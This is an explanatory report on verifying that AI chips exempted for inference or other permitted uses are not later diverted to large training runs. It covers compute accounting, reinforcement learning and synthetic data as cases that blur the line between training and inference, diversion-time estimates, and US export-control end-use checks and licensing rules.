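# Verifying Continued Exempt Use of AI Hardware After Deployment

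## Exemptions for AI hardware and the need for later checks

Verifying the continued exempt use of AI hardware means checking that chips exempted from a rule for a permitted purpose still serve that purpose months or years after installation. The rule might be an export control, a domestic licence or a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to develop a new AI model. Such rules rarely cover every chip, because the chips that could be used to build a dangerous model are also used to answer customers' questions, sort medical images and recommend videos. Diversion means putting exempt hardware to a use, or transferring it to a user or place, that the exemption does not cover. The operator is the party that owns or runs the hardware, and the verifier is the government, treaty body, auditor or other party that checks on it.

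Governments regulate AI hardware because it is easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the best ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

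### One chip, two kinds of work

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Advanced models need many accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of them, and notes that AI developers often rent this capacity from a cloud company because it costs so much to build.

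A model is a list of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the computation that sets them. To train a language model, the chips take in text, use the current parameters to predict each next word, and compare the predictions with the actual text. They then work backwards through the model to find whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. They adjust each parameter a little in the better direction and repeat the cycle with new text, for trillions of words. Inference happens afterwards, when someone asks the finished model a question. The chips then run only the prediction step, and the parameters don't change.

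Training and inference use mostly the same arithmetic. Engineers count computation in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each word fragment processed. Training takes about 6, of which 2 are for the same prediction step and 4 are for working backwards to compute corrections to the parameters. Those extra 4 are multiplications and additions of the same kind, so a chip that is good at inference already has most of what it needs for training. Training mainly adds a need for more memory and more communication between chips, since thousands of chips training one model must keep combining their corrections over the interconnect, the network links that join them.

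A designer could in principle limit a chip so that it is fit only for inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024) hope for such chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they add that not all the specialised inference chips of the time were limited enough to qualify as inference-only. Some jobs also mix training with inference, which makes it harder to define what an exemption covers.

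### What an exemption can rest on

A rule can exempt hardware based on its type. When the United States tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, it introduced an exemption for chips for consumer applications, according to the trade-law bulletin *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

A rule can also exempt small quantities. A US licence exception of January 2025 capped the total processing performance (TPP) each buyer could receive in a calendar year and required the buyer to notify the government on reaching the cap, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The exception was part of a larger rule that the government never really enforced and has now mostly rescinded, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting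 GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty with a much lower cap. It would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

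Exemptions can also depend on the user. In 2024 the United States extended its "validated end-user" programme to data centres. An operator that meets strict security requirements up front can receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each shipment, as *Export license exception expanded* describes.

Finally, an exemption can depend on use. The draft treaty would allow monitored data centres to keep running existing models but ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. US law has also had a use-based exemption since 19 November 2026 for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products to show people. Real rules often combine several of these tests. For example, a US rule on chip licences for China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, bases its tests on a chip's speed and memory bandwidth and on where the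 buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

These exemptions differ in whether and how they can lapse. An exemption for gaming chips continues to apply because the type of chip doesn't change. An exemption for small clusters can lapse if someone adds hardware or connects the cluster to another one, but either change leaves evidence that an inspector could find. Exemptions that depend on the user or the use can lapse without the chip leaving its rack, for example when one company buys another or an engineer enters a command.

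The US rule of November 2026 covers this situation. It requires a licence for advanced chips when a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s' worth, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement also applies when chips are first put to a permitted use that later changes, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. To enforce the requirement in such cases, the government still has to find out that the use has changed.

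### What a verifier may ask

A verifier of exempt chips may want to know whether a chip is present, who is using it, what it is doing, and whether any of that has changed since the last check.

Researchers try to distinguish checking where a chip is or who is using it from checking what it is used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chip location and verifying workloads (the jobs that chips run) as two separate unsolved problems. Heim and colleagues likewise separate a cloud company's checks on a customer's identity from its attempts to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one.

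US export law shows that knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, a company that could not import a chip without a licence could rent time on the same chip in another country, while the chip stayed where its export papers put it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's own announcement, states that the purpose of the new rule is to prevent such arrangements.

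Identifying both the chips and their user does not show what the chips are being used for. Suppose a data centre licensed only for inference holds 1,000 accelerators and has one customer, a firm that runs a chatbot. An inspector reads the serial numbers and finds all 1,000 chips in place. She then confirms from the contracts and login records that the customer is the firm named in the licence. That night, the firm moves most of the chips from the chatbot to training a new model. The serial numbers and contract are still correct, but nothing she checked shows what the chips are computing. To verify that, she would need the code, measurements of the chips at work, or some record that the operator could not easily forge.

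Watching a chatbot's traffic for an afternoon shows only how the hardware was used that afternoon. A check on use goes out of date much faster than a check on location, because a chip can be given another job in minutes, while moving it to another building takes trucks and people.

### Proving that a large training run did not happen

The operator of that data centre has to prove that its hardware was not used for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give two main ways to do this. The operator can show that the hardware is incapable of such a run, or that a large enough share of its chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) went to other work.

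Hardware may be incapable of a large training run because of the type of chip, the number of chips or the links between them. Sixteen H100s would have to run without pause for years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A verifier can confirm such a limit by examining the hardware, without reading any code. But engineers keep getting better at training one model across many separate sites, which weakens this basis for exemption. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a run that looks too big for any one of them. They conclude that when the adversary is a state, a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. An exemption for small clusters therefore depends on the verifier being confident that nobody is combining them.

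If the chips are capable, the operator has to account for their time. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose they are H100s and each performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second on a training job, roughly half its rated speed. One chip-hour is then 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and the month's total is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a training run that the draft treaty would ban outright. If the verifier can confirm that 700,000 of the chip-hours went to inference, the other 20,000 could have supplied only about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the banned size.

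This kind of matching is called compute accounting, and the hard part is confirmation. Unexplained time also adds up. Twenty-eight data centres like this one, each with less than 3 per cent of its time unexplained, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if their operators pooled the unexplained hours. A single data centre could reach that total in 28 months.

A third option is to switch the chips off, which Scher and Thiergart mention for emergencies and periods of transition. This defeats the purpose of an exemption, which is to keep useful services running.

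### Who might be diverting the chips

How much any of this evidence is worth depends on who might be lying.

The easiest case is a cloud customer who rents chips for inference but uses them for training. The customer has no physical access to the machines, and the cloud company may help with verification. It already holds billing records and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to develop methods that distinguish training from inference and estimate the amount of computation without examining the customer's code or data, though they say that making such methods robust against evasion remains an open challenge. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on the location or shipment of hardware.

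If the facility operator is the violator, it also owns those records. This is plausible because some leading AI firms run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with the cloud companies that serve them. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a firm's use of its own chips, so that the firm cannot avoid them by calling a training run internal. That closes a legal gap, but an outsider still needs some evidence that the operator did not produce alone.

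Scher and Thiergart mostly consider cases in which a state backs the operator. They assume a government that spends billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and potentially billions more on hiding it, physically possesses the chips, and employs some of the world's best hackers. A company would not normally slow its training by 20 per cent just to make the power readings look like inference, but a state could easily accept the delay. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that safeguards should aim to raise the cost of cheating by orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. They still think weaker measures are worth having, especially in combination. A system that catches customers and companies is often enough for a domestic regulator, but not for a treaty verifier.

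### No treaty to learn from

No international agreement now in force limits AI hardware and grants exemptions of this kind. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues is a proposal, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist. The United States and China have so far agreed only to more limited steps. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

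The evidence on exempt chips therefore has to come from neighbouring fields, and none of it fits perfectly. Export controls are enforced on real AI chips, but one government imposes them, and the places where the chips end up may not welcome its inspectors. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit permitted facilities with the consent of nearly every state, but they check for chemicals rather than how chips are used. Researchers have tried to detect training on real accelerators, though in laboratories. Engineers have also designed ways to prove how an operator used a chip, or to limit what the chip can do, but many of these have not been built. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development before anyone could use them.

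## What counts as diversion, and how much would matter

A verifier can't look for diversion until someone decides which computations count as training. Building a new model from scratch counts and answering a chatbot's users doesn't, but much of what AI developers do in 2026 falls in between.

A rule can define training by operation, as any computation that changes a model's parameters, whatever the reason. It can define training by purpose, as any computation meant to build or improve a model, even if the chips in question never change a parameter. Or it can forbid only work that totals more than some number of FLOP, such as the 10^24 in the draft treaty. All three rules would allow an ordinary chatbot and forbid a giant training run, but they give different answers for the cases below.

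### Small changes to an existing model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write discharge letters in its house style. One method that reduces the computation needed is to freeze the model's parameters and train a small added set, often less than 1 per cent of the total. The chips must still run the whole model forwards and carry the error back through it, which takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each word fragment instead of the usual 6. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million word fragments of examples, the total is 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than a day.

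A rule based on operation would count the hospital's fine-tuning as diversion, which is probably not what anyone wanted. A rule based on purpose might do the same, since the hospital is improving a model, unless the drafters specify which improvements matter. A FLOP limit would allow the fine-tuning, but only if the count starts when the fine-tuning starts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that US Executive Order 14110, now revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted towards it. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its recital 111 does include fine-tuning. If the count covers all the computation that went into the model, the hospital's one day of work could take a model over the threshold when another company did nearly all the computing. For exempt chips, it makes more sense to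 count the computation done on those chips. The drawback is that an operator can start from someone else's strong model and improve it without using much of the allowance.

Continual updating raises the question of when the FLOP count resets. Suppose an operator updates its chatbot every night using the day's feedback, and each update takes 10^22 FLOP, roughly a night's work for 1,000 H100s. Under an operation rule, each update is a violation, and so is the routine retraining of recommender systems. An update's purpose doesn't determine whether it should be allowed, because the same computation can keep a service current and improve the model. Each update uses a hundredth of the treaty's limit, so the total reaches the limit after 100 nights. Recital 111 refers to methods that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so read literally it excludes updates made after release. A FLOP rule catches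 this operator only if it applies to the cumulative total, including updates made after deployment.

### Training that looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes a lot of inference.

How much diversion would matter depends on how it is measured. A rule of thumb, also used in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), puts inference at 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training at 6. Generation is then a quarter of the computation if the software trains once on each attempt. But developers often discard attempts. If they generate ten for each one they train on, generation takes 20 FLOP for every 6 used in training, or more than three-quarters of the total.

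Generation's share can be even higher when measured by time, because a model writes its output one fragment after another and the chips spend much of the process waiting for data from memory. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives timings for two small models. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81 per cent of a typical step for one model and 87 per cent for the other. In a shorter stage before it, the shares were only 37 and 23 per cent, so a verifier has no fixed ratio to look for.

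Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the same thing for Olmo 3, a family of openly published models. For the larger reasoning model, generating attempts took about eight times as long as training on them and used 87 per cent of the energy for the last stages of training. They call this generation step "functionally identical" to a large inference service. The chips that updated the parameters sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

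These two jobs can run on different chips, and so in principle in different buildings. An operator could put the generating chips in a data centre licensed for inference and the others somewhere else. The licensed building would comply with an operation rule even though most of the work happens there. The one remaining trace would be that the generating chips need a fresh copy of the parameters after each round of training. A round lasted about eight minutes for the smaller Cantonese model. The operator of an ordinary chatbot has no reason to change its parameters that often.

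A purpose rule covers the generating chips wherever they are. A FLOP rule covers them if the count includes generation, and some developers already count this way. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of continually trained models, follows the EU guidelines by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation. Its total includes 32 chips that only scored outputs during reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also combines generation and training compute in one figure. Some of the runs it describes mix ordinary text training into the reinforcement learning updates, so separate limits for each stage would be hard to apply to them.

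A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may also not be worth the same as a FLOP spent on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so a FLOP limit set with pre-training in mind could miss a large improvement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on long tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. Both estimates can be right, since information isn't the same thing as capability, and the later stages had been so small that tripling them took little compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026) likewise attribute major recent gains to more reinforcement learning.

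Synthetic data is an even harder case. One model generates text to train another, and the chips that generate the text need no connection to the chips that do the training. The Olmo 3 team generated such data on the Frontier supercomputer, using about 4.9 million hours of AMD processor time, and trained its models on a separate cluster in Texas. An evader could use the same arrangement, though the Olmo 3 team was not evading anything. An operation rule does not cover the site that generates the data. Recital 111 does count synthetic data generation towards the FLOP total, but Epoch AI raises the question of whether the total should also include the compute used to train the larger model that generated the data.

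The operator of the site generating the text may not know that someone is using it to train another model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. If each exchange ran to 1,000 word fragments and the model used 100 billion parameters for each fragment (both guesses), generating the exchanges took about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any threshold under discussion. Only a rule based on the computation's purpose would cover this, and the verifier would have to trace the text to wherever someone trains on it. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud company could not verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

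### Research runs, and where the compute goes

Before a developer trains the model it will release, it trains many others to compare data and settings, and some of those runs fail. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over roughly the following year. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Morrison and colleagues counted chip time directly and similarly found that 82 per cent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went on development.

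An operation rule catches all these small runs, but also every student project. A purpose rule permits them if research is the exempt purpose. A FLOP limit on each model misses them because each is small. A limit on each project would work, except that the operator decides what counts as a project. The small runs matter even if the exempt facility never hosts the final run, because they show which methods work. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could replicate a leading model for a fraction of the original cost.

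For hardware exempted for inference, the most workable definition is probably a mixture that counts every computation on the exempt chips that changes a model's parameters, keeps one running total for the whole facility, and allows a modest amount. The hospital would stay within that allowance, while nightly updates and research runs would add up against it. This definition leaves out reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data generated for training elsewhere. Covering those would require a test of the computation's purpose, which needs access to code and data.

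That gap is large, judging by how developers use their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its products. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports of about $4.1 billion spent on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. So a leading developer can truthfully attribute roughly half of its chip time to inference, even without counting the attempts its models write during training.

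The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning is less certain, because companies rarely disclose it. Epoch AI estimates that until about late 2024, most language models had 100 times more pre-training than later training. For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of all GPU-hours, excluding synthetic data. The Cantonese project, which started from existing models, used 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. Neither project comes from a frontier developer, but both sets of figures suggest a shift towards training that looks like inference.

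### Whether to limit inference as well

A regime that exempts inference assumes that inference is safe. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this assumption is out of date, because a finished model can become more capable without further training. It can reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best, and other software can let it use tools and remember earlier work. Developers can also compress models to run on consumer hardware, which data-centre rules don't cover. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model does much more work per answer. Nobody has measured this trade-off, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below the thresholds in both the AI Act and the revoked US order.

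If Ansari is right, the exemption itself is a problem, as well as being hard to check. A verifier could confirm that every chip in a building ran only inference and still miss something dangerous. Ansari therefore rates twenty ways to oversee inference and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, such as the token counts that cloud companies keep for billing. But none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. They are much better suited to watching customers than to watching the operator, who is often the party that a verifier of exempt hardware has to worry about.

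Training limits are still useful despite this argument, but in a smaller role. Ansari accepts that they remain a "useful pre-screen", a low-effort way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A stronger point in their favour comes from an Epoch AI piece on the cost of inference, which says that more reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference. If so, a limit on training still holds back capabilities that an operator can't get by running more inference. Monitoring inference also intrudes much more on users than monitoring training, since it means examining individual queries. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but allow that international agreements may later need to cover inference or the later stages of training. That order seems reasonable, provided nobody takes "inference only" to mean harmless.

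### How long a diverted run would take

Whatever the definition, a verifier needs to know how big a diversion has to be before it matters. The time a run takes is

t = C / (n × f × p × u)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, n is the number of chips, f is the share of them diverted, p is each chip's peak speed and u is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves.

This calculation uses C = 10^26, the figure from the revoked US order, purely as an illustration. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 0.4 is a fair utilisation for a well-run job. If all 100,000 chips in a facility are diverted, the denominator is 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table adds smaller diverted shares, a smaller facility, and a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 1,743,000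 H100s.

| Chips | All diverted | One fifth diverted | One hundredth diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 4 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 8 years |
| 1,743,000 | 40 hours | 8 days | 5½ months |

The last row slightly overstates what a cheat could do, because a fleet spread over many sites would not reach a utilisation of 0.4 on a single job. Denain and Wu assume 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and lower figures for reinforcement learning. At 0.1, the 29 days become 116. Making the chips look busy with inference also slows training, but an operator who gives up a fifth of its speed to do this finishes in 36 days instead of 29, which is hardly a deterrent. The hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart would like to impose would turn 29 days into about eight years.

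The formula also gives the smallest diversion worth catching. If the aim is to stop anyone from completing such a run within a year, the verifier can tolerate diversion of up to about 79 per cent of the chips at a site with 10,000, 8 per cent at a site with 100,000, and less than half of 1 per cent in the largest fleet. A single percentage for every operator would therefore be far too strict for small sites or far too loose for big ones. Chip-hours are a better measure. The run needs about 69 million of them, wherever they come from, and ten operators with 100,000 chips each could supply them in a year by each diverting 0.8 per cent. Monitoring only the leading AI developers would not be enough, since Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

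Inspectors also need to detect diversion early enough to act on it. An inspector who visits a fully diverted site of 100,000 chips every three months could miss three complete training runs between visits. If the operator diverts only a fifth of the chips, she will visit at least once during the run, but that may not help. Training software routinely saves its progress, so the operator can stop the day before she comes and resume the day after. She therefore needs evidence about the weeks between visits, and she needs it before anyone copies the finished model, because shutting down the chips won't remove the copies.

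All these times shrink as training methods improve. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, as Epoch AI thinks they roughly did for pre-training when reasoning models arrived, every entry in the table falls by a factor of ten. A fixed limit of 10^26 would therefore permit more capable models each year, and if the regulator lowered it to keep up, the verifier would have to detect smaller diversions. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, a site with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 7 hours, or in 29 days using 1 per cent of its chips.

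## Export-control checks on where and how chips are used

The United States already sends officials abroad to check what buyers have done with American goods. In an end-use check, a government verifies, before or after shipment, that an exported item is with the stated user and in the stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these checks on all the goods it controls, including accelerators, and they are the closest thing to a working inspection system for AI chips.

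### From signed statement to site visit

Checks begin with written statements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR Sections*, an older text of the export regulations, lets exporters support some licence applications with statements signed by the foreign purchaser and the final recipient. Buyers that BIS has previously failed to verify must do more. According to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*, they must give a physical address, clearly declare the end use, promise not to use the item in any prohibited way, and agree to cooperate with US checks, all in writing. For an AI data centre, the declared use might be a single line, such as "commercial inference".

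Before deciding on a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do a pre-licence check, sending someone to see whether the buyer is genuine. If it grants the licence, it can attach conditions, which become the standard for judging the buyer later. After the goods arrive, it can do a post-shipment verification, sending someone to confirm that the buyer received them lawfully and is using them as declared. BIS can do this even for goods that needed no licence, according to its page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. Export control officers make most of these visits.

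The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how a visit is arranged and carried out. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes some for a check. Once a supervisor approves, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a date through the US embassy. The officer goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices. The officer then writes a trip report recommending a rating, and the supervisor makes the final decision.

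Each check receives one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the user is complying fully with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or goods that have gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or couldn't be found.

After an unfavourable rating, the specialist is supposed to open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers extra scrutiny of later licence applications. An unverified company also goes on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List. Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* explains that exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply a company on that list and need a signed statement for every shipment, even though the company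 has not been found guilty of anything. The harshest step is adding a company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from any item under US export rules unless BIS grants a licence.

Each check covers one export transaction, and a favourable rating ends it. BIS may visit the same company again over another shipment, but the process does not require anyone to return and confirm that the first shipment is still in its declared use.

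### How many checks, and what they find

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 took place before a licence decision and 1,786 after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. Trade-promotion staff, whose main job is to help American companies sell abroad, do some of the rest. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in a 2025 study of firearms exports that BIS had no guidance on keeping checks separate from trade promotion.

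BIS has few officers overseas to make these checks. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30 (Axios, 2025). If it had 12 all year, each made an average of about 135 checks, or two to three a week, across all controlled products. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, the head of BIS asked for money to raise that number to 65 and said that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026).

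The May audit gives results for the 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable (about 6 per cent, where they found signs of a violation) and 94 unverified (14 per cent, where they reached no answer). BIS picked these shipments because it suspected that goods were being diverted to Russia, so the rates may be quite different for AI chips.

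The favourable ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that specialists had left shipping records or other evidence out of the case system for 111 of them. For seven, the specialists couldn't find any documents, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided ratings without seeing the photographs or emails the officers had collected. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

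The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) gives yearly figures for China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
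| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The last column makes coverage look worse than it is, because the totals include all recorded exports, and presumably most of those are harmless. But BIS also lost track of some of the checks it had chosen to make. Of the 642 in the table, 99 were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had rated them and sent them to a supervisor, and half had been open for more than a year. Thirteen checks had unfavorable results, but nobody added the Chinese companies to the watch list. BIS managers learned of these problems from the auditors.

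The 23 missed checks covered goods worth $1.75 million, less than the price of sixty H100s, so the goods probably did not include a large AI cluster. The missed checks matter more as a sign of how the system handles a backlog. A regime for exempt chips would need many more visits, all of them on time.

### How China comes to admit inspectors

A US officer can't enter a Chinese data centre without China's consent. BIS schedules its visits with the host government, which can delay or block them. The United States can respond to a refusal by imposing penalties.

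Since October 2022, BIS has set two deadlines for checks that a host government blocks, according to JD Supra. If the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Unverified List. If the check is still blocked 60 days after that, BIS starts proceedings to put the company on the Entity List. A company can therefore be listed because of its government's refusal, even if it would have welcomed the visit.

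The policy seems to have at least improved access. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began in the same month as the policy. A BIS official later credited the policy with continued improvement in Chinese cooperation, according to Export Compliance Daily. But BIS was also tightening chip controls at the time and may have requested more checks, so the policy's deadlines may not explain the whole increase.

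This pressure depends on Chinese companies wanting American goods. It also doesn't produce surprise visits, since BIS has to give notice and agree on a date. That notice matters little for checking whether a company exists, but a great deal for checking what a computer was doing last week.

### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

The data-centre validated end-user programme comes closest to continuing supervision. Ordinary checks follow a shipment, but this programme approves a facility, and the approval carries duties that last. The Federal Register (2024) sets out what an applicant had to provide under the original rule:

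- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and any dealings with companies on US restricted lists
- plans for guarding the building, controlling who can log in, and logging and monitoring activity
- a technology control plan describing how much computing power each end use requires
- agreement to on-site reviews by US officials, who would look for both misuse and diversion of computing resources.

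The operator's government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. Approved data centres had to report twice a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add conditions, such as a ban on supplying countries of concern with computing power above set thresholds. Data centres in China were not eligible. BIS tells applicants to the wider programme that they must use the goods for civil purposes only and consent in writing to periodic on-site reviews.

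These checks could reveal a change from inference to training if reviewers looked for one. Suppose an operator's control plan assigns 90 per cent of its chips to a chatbot and 10 per cent to research. A reviewer with access to the job logs could compare them with the plan and ask why half the chips had spent March on a single job. This is a rough form of compute accounting, with the control plan serving as the required declaration.

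Operators don't have to list training and inference separately in their applications, though, and they keep the logs themselves. A report every six months would also come too late to stop a large training run. The programme is better suited to catching an operator that serves a forbidden customer than one that changes how it uses its own chips.

### The 2025 statement on training

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025) addresses companies that use advanced chips to train models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Supplying chips for such training may require a licence if the supplier has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

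The statement also covers chips that have already been delivered. US export law counts a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer, so a cloud company may need a licence to start using chips it already owns for this kind of training, and switching them from inference without one can break the law. The November 2026 rule on remote access relies on the same idea.

BIS defines training here as feeding large amounts of data into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. This fits pre-training and fine-tuning, but fits less well where a data centre only generates the attempts or synthetic text that another site trains on. A separate clause covers any support by a US person that "may assist" the training, so it may catch some of these cases. There is no FLOP threshold, so in principle small training runs also count.

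However, the statement provides for no reports, visits or measurements that would reveal the change. Whether the rule applies depends on what the supplier knows, and BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", meaning they can't avoid the rule by refusing to look. BIS directs them to warning signs in a customer's behaviour and to guidance on due diligence. A cloud company that notices a customer moving from inference to a suspicious training job then has a legal reason to stop. But when an operator trains on its own chips, the statement gives nobody else a way to find out.

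### The 2026 licences for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused applications to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. In return, the exporter has to provide a long set of certifications.

Several requirements concern the people who will use the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must send BIS a description of how it does so. The exporter must also list any remote users the chips will serve who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other specified places, or whose parent company is based there. Military and intelligence users must not have access, even over the cloud. The exporter also has to describe the physical security of the site.

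The rule also restricts access to models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on such a model's parameters to any user not named in the licence unless BIS agrees, and it may not give a banned military user remote access to the model. These conditions make sense only if BIS expects the chips to train models, and the rule mentions training and inference together as services the buyer may offer customers.

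Under the testing requirement, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before a shipment leaves the United States and confirm their speed, memory and connection bandwidth. This stops an exporter from passing off a stronger chip as a permitted one. The laboratory never sees the chips again, so the requirement does not check how they are used.

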